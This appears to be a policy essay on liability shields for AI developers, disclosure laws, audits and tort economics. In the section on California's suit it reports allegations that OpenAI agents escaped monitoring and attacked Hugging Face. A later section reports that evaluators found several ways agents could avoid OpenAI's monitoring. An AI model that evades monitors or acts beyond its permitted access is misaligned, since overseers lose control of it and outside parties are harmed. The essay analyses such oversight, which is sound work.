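A patient would ask for the records of the pharmacists' check only if something had already made her doubt that it took place. Investors often get their first reason for doubt from people whose job is to check. Public companies follow common accounting standards, so reported revenue means much the same thing from one company to the next, and an outside auditor tests the figures every year. A company that discovers a material error must publicly correct its past accounts. The SEC can demand documents on suspicion, and it pays whistleblowers a share of the large penalties they help it collect.

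AI has a rough equivalent for each of these, but the equivalents are newer and cover less.

| What exposes a false company statement | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting standards | Each developer's own safety framework and test methods | Two developers can count errors or training data differently |
| Yearly audits | Illinois audits from 2028, and evaluators whom developers invite in | Neither has to check claims about training data |
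| Restatements | A revised model card or framework | Developers need not list what they changed |
| SEC investigations | Investigations by state attorneys general and the FTC | Nobody reviews model cards as routinely as the SEC's staff reviews filings |
| Whistleblowers | State protection for some safety staff | Most other employees fall outside it |

### What three states make developers publish

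State legislatures created several of these equivalents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are so alike that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models across the country.

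Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the Illinois duties. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A model card can serve as the report. A developer that earns more than $500 million a year, together with its affiliates, must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. From 2028 it must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it measures and reduces such risks. California already requires frameworks from its large developers.

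Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One patient's bleed is far below that threshold. The required report also doesn't have to mention training data. California leaves that to the high-level summaries under AB 2013.

### The rules against false statements

According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how it manages them, or whether it is complying with its framework. Falsely claiming to have tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons would break this rule, but the developer of the dosing model could make up the pharmacists' check without breaking it. A state would have to challenge the dosing claim under general consumer law, as Texas did in the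 Pieces case.

The California rule exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added the exemption late and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer that sincerely but wrongly reported that its model had refused all 500 requests for help with a weapon, without anyone checking the report against the logs, acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. The state can therefore punish some careless false statements. Neither the securities safe harbour nor the RISE Act's clause on knowing misrepresentation would let a private plaintiff do the same. Legislators could close that gap in the RISE Act by borrowing California's wording.

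The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that saved $1 million by reporting a test it never ran would at worst break even financially after its first fine. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, which expressly gives injured people no right to sue under it. In California and New York, too, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

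Employees are the people most likely to know that a test never happened. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. California's protection is similarly narrow after late amendments, which Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An employee who bought the training data or ran the dosing tests would probably have to rely on general employment law.

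### Audits in Illinois

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complained that California had no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement, it argued, would therefore depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the law firm Latham & Watkins agrees that neither California nor New York has anything like the audits Illinois will require.

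From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must know frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover material departures from the requirements, the developer's internal controls, and the methods the auditor used. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state and keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years. An investigator could later demand the full report, so the audit can serve as evidence even if the public version is mostly redacted.

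The auditor checks the developer against the act's framework requirements, but the developer writes the framework and can make it easier to follow by promising less. An auditor would have no reason to open the training data unless the developer had made a promise about it in the framework, such as that it had removed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as public companies do, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's work.

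### How well developers have disclosed so far

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, describes California's law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while empowering government bodies to check it. The review concludes that, a year after the law passed, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

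*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to new questions and newly added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. IBM scored 95, and the large frontier developers came in the middle. Among the six companies in every edition since 2023, OpenAI dropped from second place to sixth and Anthropic rose from fifth to second, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

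Training data was among the weakest subjects. Companies scored poorly on it in 2023 and 2024, and again on both of the 2025 index's data categories, which cover how developers acquired their data and what it contains. Stanford HAI calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training data. The 2025 index came out just before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so it can't show whether those laws helped. It also measures how much a company reveals, so a company could score well with a detailed but false account.

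Developers' corrections are harder to follow than restated financial accounts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through them. In their own explanations, developers did not identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if vague mentions count as identification. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to identify these than changes that strengthened one. In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with different text but kept the same address or version label.

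An AI system did the first round of coding and only one person reviewed it, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the remedy hardly depends on them. California requires a developer to justify a material change but not to list what changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its main safety policy since version 2.2, which takes almost no work. But it withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes against them. A developer could likewise withdraw the model card that the patient's doctor read.

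A missing document is much easier to spot than a false one. Nolan (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny an investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a broader accusation the group made in September. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but its reports on three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers.

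OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the law. It had tested the models under the older framework, but according to the Midas Project that framework does not assess loss of control. Anyone could have found this gap by comparing the two documents online. If OpenAI had published tiers and claimed to have based them on tests it never ran, the Midas Project would have found no such mismatch between the documents.

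### California's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

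OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI missed signs that the agents had escaped and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

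If the allegations are right, Hugging Face, the victim, exposed the false assurances, but only after the damage was done. A hospital would be much worse at detecting false assurances. Hugging Face could see intruders in its own systems, but when a patient bleeds after taking a blood thinner, the bleeding may look like a known side effect of the drug.

The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding the rest, and companies often negotiate over subpoenas. Still, an attorney general with subpoena powers and a team of lawyers says he couldn't get a full list of incidents in the weeks before he sued, and the patient's lawyer couldn't issue a subpoena until after filing suit.

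### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders now have better access than a regulator does. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

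OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier test of OpenAI's systems suggests what such access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR reported in October that they found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error). OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No one could have discovered this gap by reading a model card, and it concerns the same subject as the assurances that California disputes.

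The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If an evaluator learned that nobody had checked the dosing answers, but held off publishing for two months at the developer's request, doctors would go on relying on the claim during that time. A legislature that wanted to base a shield on these evaluations would need to decide who can end the evaluator's access, and whether publication can be delayed when an evaluator finds that a published claim is false.

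### Michigan's exception for fraud

Finding a lie helps an injured person only if the law lets her use it. In 1995 Michigan gave drug makers an immunity much like the proposed one for AI. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a drug, and the drug and its label complied with that approval, an injured patient could not sue the manufacturer for product liability. The manufacturer lost this immunity if it had intentionally withheld required information from the FDA or misrepresented it, and the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. A similar exception covered bribery.

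In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), people who blamed bone screws for their spinal injuries claimed that a consultant had helped the screws' maker deceive the FDA about what the screws were for. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred their claim, because punishing fraud on the FDA was the agency's own job and companies afraid of such suits might submit far more paperwork than it needed.

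*Buckman* involved a claim for the fraud itself, while a Michigan patient had an ordinary claim over a dangerous drug and needed to prove fraud only to defeat the company's immunity. Federal courts disagreed over whether that difference mattered. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, held that it mostly did not, and that patients could use the exception only if the federal government itself had found fraud. The court kept the immunity in force without the rest of the exception, which gave drug makers more protection than Michigan's legislators had voted for.

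The Second Circuit, in New York, disagreed in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006), a case about Michigan residents who had taken the diabetes drug Rezulin. Judge Calabresi reasoned that these were traditional tort claims and that Michigan could decide when its own immunity applied. The Supreme Court took the case as *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* and split four to four in 2008. The tie left the Second Circuit's ruling in place but set no precedent, so a patient's rights depended on which federal court heard her case. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, effective February 2024.

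The RISE Act would largely avoid this problem, since it is itself a federal law and its disclosures go to professionals, not to an agency. State shields are more vulnerable to it. Illinois's SB 3444 would have let a developer qualify through an agreement with a federal agency that tests its models. If the developer had deceived the federal testers, patients trying to prove it in a state court would have immediately faced the *Buckman* argument. Legislators could reduce the danger by basing protection on statements made to the public, and by providing that the immunity ends if a court strikes down the exception for fraud. Under such a provision, striking down Michigan's fraud exception would also have removed the immunity, which would have favoured patients.

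### Which claims somebody can check now

What it takes to check a developer's claim depends mostly on whether the evidence is public, in the model, or in the company's files. The hours below are rough estimates, assuming a pharmacist spends three minutes on each answer.

| Claim | Who can check it today | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| "We publish the assessments our framework promises" | Anyone | A few hours of reading |
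| "The current model makes dosing errors in under 1% of answers" | A hospital with access to the model | 300 answers, or 15 hours |
| "It makes errors in under one in 10,000 answers" | The same hospital, in principle | 30,000 answers, or 1,500 hours |
| "Pharmacists checked 10,000 answers" | Someone with the developer's records | A sample of about 60 reviews |
| "Trained only on licensed data" | Someone with the training data and every contract | Possibly millions of documents |

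Both counts assume that the hospital finds no errors. The hospital would also be testing only the model on sale now. If the developer has replaced the version that injured the patient, the developer may be the only one still able to run the old version.

The pharmacists' check is easy to verify from inside the company. If the developer had skipped one review in twenty, an auditor who picked 60 answers at random and asked to see the review of each would have about a 95% chance of finding a gap. If nobody had done any reviews, one request would be enough, unless someone had forged the records. An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI might check a comparable claim in a day if it fell within the agreed scope, and a regulator could check it with a subpoena that the company obeyed.

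Claims about training data take the most work to check. If one document in a million is unlicensed, an auditor who samples 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of finding one, and would need to sample roughly three million for a 95% chance. Software can do most of the matching if the developer recorded where each document came from. Without that record, even an evaluator with full access could not confirm the claim. None of the three state laws requires developers to keep one.

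## What a shield does to safety and to injured people

A model card protects people only if somebody reads it and acts on it, even when an auditor has confirmed every line. Investors who read about a risk can pay less for the shares, which compensates them in advance. The patient who received the excessive dose had no such compensation, and neither would drivers on a bridge whose loads a model had miscalculated.

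Supporters of a shield can reply that others will act on the card for them. A hospital can refuse to buy a risky model, an insurer can charge more to cover its use, and a regulator can step in. How well this works depends largely on who would have to pay for the harm.

### How much safety disclosure can buy

Suppose a precaution costing $4 million would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost. A developer that had to pay for the whole accident would take it.

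Now suppose a shield blocks every claim, but the developer must publish the risk accurately. Customers will pay more for the safer model only to the extent that they would bear the harm themselves. If they bear 20% of it, the precaution is worth at most $2 million to them, and a developer that spent $4 million on it would lose money. The developer would therefore disclose the 2% risk without reducing it. If customers bear all the harm, they would pay up to $10 million more, and the developer would take the precaution. The developer breaks even when customers bear 40% of the harm.

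These figures overstate the benefit of disclosure because they assume that every customer reads the card, understands the difference between 1% and 2%, and has another model to choose from.

A hospital bears part of the cost of harm to its patients, because they can sue it or its doctors for malpractice. But malpractice requires carelessness, and a doctor who relied on a model that had been right for months may not have been careless. In that case, neither the doctor nor the shielded developer would owe the patient anything. As models improve, relying on them will more often be reasonable, so this gap would grow.

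Malpractice insurers have the same blind spot, because although they can study a model card more thoroughly than a doctor can, they lose money only on claims that their policyholders must pay. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they follow the rules. Nuclear operators can be liable for accidents, so their insurers can lose money when accidents happen. The insurer of an immune developer would have much less reason to ask about the developer's tests.

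A regulator can act on behalf of people who have no contract with anyone involved, but only if it has the power to make a developer fix a dangerous model or stop selling it. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 creates that power.

Lawmakers could instead pass a narrower shield that blocks only the customers' claims and lets everyone else sue. With the same figures, the precaution would still save the developer $8 million in expected damages, which is more than it costs.

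### Liability and safety rules

In deterrence theory, the threat of damages is a price on risk, and a company can lower that price by being careful. Steven Shavell, the Harvard law professor who developed much of this theory, argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that four factors determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

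Developers understand their models better than any agency does, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. This favours liability over regulation. Two other factors favour regulation, since a disaster could cost more than a developer owns, and an injured patient may never find out that a model chose her dose. The cost of running each system could favour either one, because courts spend money only after somebody has been hurt, but each case is expensive.

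*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators misjudge risks because they know too little about them, and companies that face only lawsuits take too little care because they may never have to pay for the harm they cause. The weaknesses of lawsuits are therefore a reason to add safety rules, whereas a disclosure-based shield removes lawsuits and adds only disclosure requirements.

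### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a drawback of disclosure itself. In its model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause, and the law either requires the company to publish what it learns or lets it choose whether to.

A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose half of all dosing models are safe. Hospitals will pay a developer $10 million for a model they know is safe, $2 million for one they know is dangerous, and $6 million for one that nobody has tested. If the developer must publish any result, testing gives it an even chance of $10 million or $2 million. The average is $6 million, exactly what it would earn without testing, so even a cheap test isn't worth paying for. (In the full model a test keeps some value, because a company that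 knows the result can set a better price.)

If the developer can stay silent, it will publish a good result and hide a bad one. Hospitals will be suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a developer hiding a bad result from one that never tested. If two in five developers test, a silent one is worth $5 million on average. Testing now brings in either $10 million or $5 million, an average of $7.5 million, while not testing brings in $5 million. More developers therefore test, and hospitals learn about more of the safe models but none of the dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for the public.

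The same result holds when companies are liable for negligence, because in the model every company takes enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, buyers receive compensation for any harm, so they don't need to know the risk and the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference. But if buyers can reduce the danger by being careful, a strictly liable company wants to publish even bad news. A developer that had to pay for every overdose would want doctors to double-check doses for patients with weak kidneys, and immunity would remove that motive.

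The RISE Act falls between the two disclosure rules. A developer with bad test results would risk its sales by disclosing them or its immunity by withholding them, while a developer that never ran the tests could keep both. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would clearly be best if the government could also perfectly control how much companies test. In practice, its control is limited. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. A shield could likewise require developers to test dosing advice, but those tests might leave out patients with weak kidneys unless the drafters thought to include them.

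The model covers only harm to buyers. Bystanders don't buy anything, so their losses would not affect demand, however much the developer disclosed.

### The case for a shield

Liability can also make companies too cautious. Suppose the precaution in the earlier example cost $15 million instead of $4 million. Skipping it would be reasonable, because the precaution would prevent only $10 million of expected harm. But a jury would judge the decision after a billion-dollar accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did beforehand. A developer that expected this might buy the precaution anyway or delay the model. If the model would have caught mistakes by tired doctors, the delay would leave some patients worse off.

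Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, accepts much of this argument. A developer earns only part of its model's benefit to society but could have to pay for the harm. Legal costs and courts' mistakes add to this burden, so even negligence law may discourage useful releases. He cites research that credits a federal shield for vaccine makers with reviving the vaccine market. That shield came with a programme to compensate injured people, but neither AI bill would create one.

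The most striking evidence for a shield comes from small aircraft. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews conclude that this increase cut sales of new aircraft by 90% and left pilots flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

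Lawsuits probably do not explain the whole fall in sales, since fuel prices and the wider economy also affect demand for planes. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a hospital might similarly keep an old AI model if liability delayed a safer one. So far there is little sign of this among frontier developers. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems, and they are doing so under ordinary tort law.

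Supporters also argue that developers would keep more candid test records if plaintiffs couldn't use them. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can also reward the riskier way of releasing a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs that plaintiffs could use to prove the model's part in a cyberattack. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Negligence law limits this problem, because a court can find that the release itself was careless. A shield would also remove the reward for riskier releases, but only by freeing the developer from liability in both cases.

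### What scholars of AI liability want

Most of the scholars Ramakrishnan surveys agree that developers should face liability but disagree about how strict it should be. Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law holds developers liable only for skipping a reasonable precaution, so it doesn't cover failures that nobody could have predicted or prevented. Strict liability would make developers consider the risk of such failures when deciding whether to release a model.

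Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

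They also disagree about how to protect useful AI. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI that benefit society. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from blocking a useful function because a few people might misuse it. A subsidy for each useful function might prevent this, but the government would need a lot of expertise to run it.

A 2016 proposal by Matthew Scherer comes closest to a conditional shield. He would ordinarily impose strict liability on AI that a special agency had not certified as safe, and treat developers of certified AI more leniently. To get a certificate, a developer would have to convince the agency that its system was safe, whereas it could qualify for a disclosure-based shield by accurately describing a dangerous system.

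Lawsuits also uncover information. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers directly helped start some car recalls, and studies that found companies are deterred more by damage to their reputation than by the money they pay. To prove carelessness, a plaintiff has to find out what the developer tested and which of its employees objected. This can reveal facts that a model card is unlikely to include, such as managers overruling the safety staff.

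Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits are enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He writes that these capabilities are now emerging, and he wants officials or neutral experts to have legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt. His change of mind is a reason to add regulation to tort law, and he still wants courts to expand developers' duties.

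### A shield for old aircraft

Congress has tried a shield in the industry that Nelson and Drews studied, general aviation, which excludes airline and military flying. Annual sales of general aviation aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers could face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Under the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, nobody can sue the manufacturer over an accident that happens more than 18 years after it first delivered the aircraft. The act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying a scheduled passenger service. A new part gets its own 18-year period.

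The manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly misrepresented required safety information to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or concealed or withheld it. The information must be causally linked to the injury, and the plaintiff must allege specific facts in the complaint, much as investors must under the PSLRA. This exception is broader than the RISE Act's fraud clause in one useful way, because it expressly covers withheld information as well as false statements.

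The act also preserves claims by passengers travelling for emergency medical treatment and by people who weren't aboard, such as a family whose house the plane hit. It therefore mainly blocks claims by people who chose to fly. The RISE Act has no such exceptions. If Congress added them, the patient and the drivers on the bridge could still sue.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied accidents from 1982 to 2003 in a sample of 20,000 aircraft. They compared planes older than 18 years with younger ones, before and after the act, and adjusted for age, model and year. Once a plane's manufacturer was no longer liable, the plane's chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from a starting point of 0.74%. A second test, which followed planes past their 18th birthday in the years after 1994, gave almost the same result. When they pretended that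 Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, so it probably wasn't due to something else that happens to planes at that age. The final version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), puts the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

The manufacturers had designed and built these planes many years earlier, so the end of liability couldn't make the designs safer. But owners stopped flying some old planes and cut night flying by about two thirds from an already low level. The researchers also looked at accidents that officials blamed on weather alone, which should strike careful and careless pilots about equally. After the act, the older planes in these accidents were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their pilots were more likely to have filed flight plans. The underlying problem is moral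 hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage.

Some of the fall reflects less flying, because the study counted accidents per plane per year, not per hour flown. The size of the safety gain is also uncertain. The 2008 version estimated that the act would prevent about 58 deaths a year, but it found a fall only in minor accidents, which rarely kill anyone. According to Tabarrok's summary, the final version also found a fall in major accidents that involved no mechanical failure, which fits better with the idea that pilots became more careful.

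### When AI users could play the pilot's part

Helland and Tabarrok warn that their results may not apply to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and plane owners have plenty of safety information. A pilot also decides when to fly and is on board if the plane crashes.

A company that lets an AI agent manage the company's files is in a similar position. It can restrict the agent's access and keep backups, and it loses its own data if it does neither. Barring the company from suing might well make it more careful. The hospital case is much less similar, because the doctor controls the dose but the patient suffers the bleed. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own medicine bears the harm herself, but she usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

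The timing of the aircraft law matters too. In Helland and Tabarrok's theory, when maker and owner share the cost of an accident, both have too little reason to be careful. The act may have avoided this for older planes, because the manufacturers designed them expecting to be sued and the owners later flew them knowing that they couldn't sue. An AI shield would apply from the day of release, so a developer would know about it while deciding how much to test. Developers can also keep changing a model that they run on their own servers, whereas Cessna can't redesign a plane it has already sold.

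The study therefore can't show how immunity affects the care a manufacturer takes, which is the main question for AI. Its method depends on that level of care having already been fixed.

Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the 1994 act, even though their members would lose the right to sue. This suggests that the associations expected pilots to gain more from a healthy aircraft industry than they would lose in compensation. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is much weaker evidence of a public benefit, because OpenAI would have received the protection.

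### Harms larger than a developer can pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines people who cause accidents they can't fully pay for. They can't lose more than they own, so any harm beyond that costs them nothing. Shavell (2005) adds that they take up dangerous activities too often. In the earlier example, a fully liable developer with only $300 million would skip the $4 million precaution, because cutting the risk by one percentage point would save it just $3 million.

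Ramakrishnan gives a larger example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose basic, advanced or comprehensive safety measures. The last three columns of the table show what each choice would cost the developer on average, including the measures themselves and any damages it would pay. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

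| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Strict liability | Negligence, if advanced measures are enough | Negligence, if only comprehensive measures are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

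The public would be best off with the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million and prevent $3.8 billion of expected harm. A developer that cared only about money would choose the lowest figure in its column. Under strict liability, it would take only the basic measures. Under negligence, it would pay for the advanced ones if they were enough to avoid a finding of negligence.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger options. But on his figures, financial incentives alone would not lead it to adopt the comprehensive measures, because even if a court required them, taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy would be cheaper. A regulator could avoid this problem by refusing to let the developer release the model without the comprehensive measures. With complete immunity, the developer would pay only for the measures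 themselves, so its cheapest choice would be to adopt none.

Ramakrishnan also worries about the period between a disaster and the court's judgment. A developer that expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it may rush out a more dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Victims who sue a bankrupt company may recover little, but they would still share whatever it had, and the fear of losing everything leads developers to take at least the basic measures in the table. Under SB 3444, victims of a covered disaster would have received nothing from a qualifying developer. American law on nuclear accidents takes a middle course. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get, which pays victims quickly but may fall far short of the damage. They suggest that a similar cap could encourage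 AI developers to accept strict documentation standards.

### Who pays under a shield

A shield shifts the cost of an injury from the developer to the injured person. Suppose one in 100,000 of the dosing model's answers causes an injury that costs $500,000, or an average of $5 per answer. If the developer must pay for these injuries, it can add about $5 to the price of each answer, which spreads the cost across every hospital that uses the model. A rival with a safer model can charge less. If the developer is immune, each answer can be $5 cheaper, but an occasional patient faces a loss of $500,000.

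In practice, lawsuits spread the cost of injuries imperfectly. Many injured patients never sue, negligence law compensates only those who can prove carelessness, and lawyers take a share of what patients win. Some of the money a shield saves would therefore never have reached patients. The savings would go to the developer, or to hospitals if competition forced prices down.

The patient's health insurance might cover her treatment, and public benefits might replace some of her wages. An insurer could normally try to recover its costs from a careless developer, but the RISE Act's immunity appears broad enough to block that claim too. Other policyholders and taxpayers would then pay for much of the harm, although they have no say in how the developer tests its model. The patient would bear the rest unless she could prove that her doctor had been careless.

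## Other ways to reward or compel disclosure

Legislators can require or encourage developers to disclose information without cancelling the patient's claim over the wrong dose. The designs in the table would weaken her legal position much less than the RISE Act would, and some would leave her better off than she is now.

| Design | What the developer gives | What it gets | What the injured person keeps |
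|---|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Written statements about tests and known problems | Limits on the use of those statements against it | Her claim over the product, proved with other evidence |
| Presumption of care | Access for a private certifier | A court assumes that it was careful | Her claim, if she can overturn the assumption |
| Court-ordered evidence | Relevant records, when a judge orders it | Nothing | Her claim, and a presumed defect if the developer withholds the records |
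| Leniency for incident reports | A prompt report to the government | Lighter treatment by regulators | All her claims |
| Mutual insurance | Premiums, and access for the insurer | Cover against claims | All her claims, and a better chance of payment |

### Protecting what a developer says

In the late 1990s many computer systems stored the year as two digits, and nobody knew how many would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies wanted to know whether their suppliers' systems would keep working, but suppliers were reluctant to answer because a customer could later use the answer in court. Congress responded by passing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998.

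Under the act, a supplier could label a written statement a "Year 2000 readiness disclosure". Customers who sued the supplier generally couldn't use the statement to prove that its contents were true. If a supplier admitted in such a disclosure that its billing software failed on dates after 1999, a customer could still sue over the failure, but had to prove the fault another way, such as by testing the software.

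The act also protected suppliers whose statements were wrong. A plaintiff had to show that the statement was material and that the supplier knew it was false, meant to mislead, or recklessly ignored whether it was true. This required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". The act didn't stop regulators from suing, and it didn't protect claims in advertisements aimed at consumers.

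A similar law for AI would let the dosing developer disclose that its model overdosed 3% of test patients with weak kidneys. The patient could still sue over her bleed. She couldn't use the published figure to prove the error rate, but she could demand the test logs behind it. She might also try to use the figure only to show what the developer knew, which the 1998 wording did not clearly rule out. Legislators would need to settle that point, because much of what developers fear is evidence of their own knowledge.

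The law would give the developer too much protection for false claims. If the developer carelessly misstated how many answers pharmacists had checked, nobody could sue over it, and the same may be true under the RISE Act. Legislators could keep the rule on evidence and drop the rule on false statements, since a developer can be candid without being protected from suits over careless errors.

The 1998 act's effect is hard to tell because it covered every business at once. Companies would also have disclosed more in 1999 under almost any law, since a fixed deadline was approaching and the SEC had already told public companies in the summer of 1998 to describe their readiness. Everyone learned within days of the new year whose systems worked, but there will be no comparable date for finding out whether a claim about an AI model is false.

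In 1999 Congress went further and limited lawsuits over the computer failures themselves, partly by giving defendants time to fix a problem before a suit could proceed. Even with a national deadline months away, it exempted claims for personal injury and wrongful death from these limits.

### A presumption for certified developers

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have rewarded developers for submitting to outside checks. In one version, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in suits over injury or property damage.

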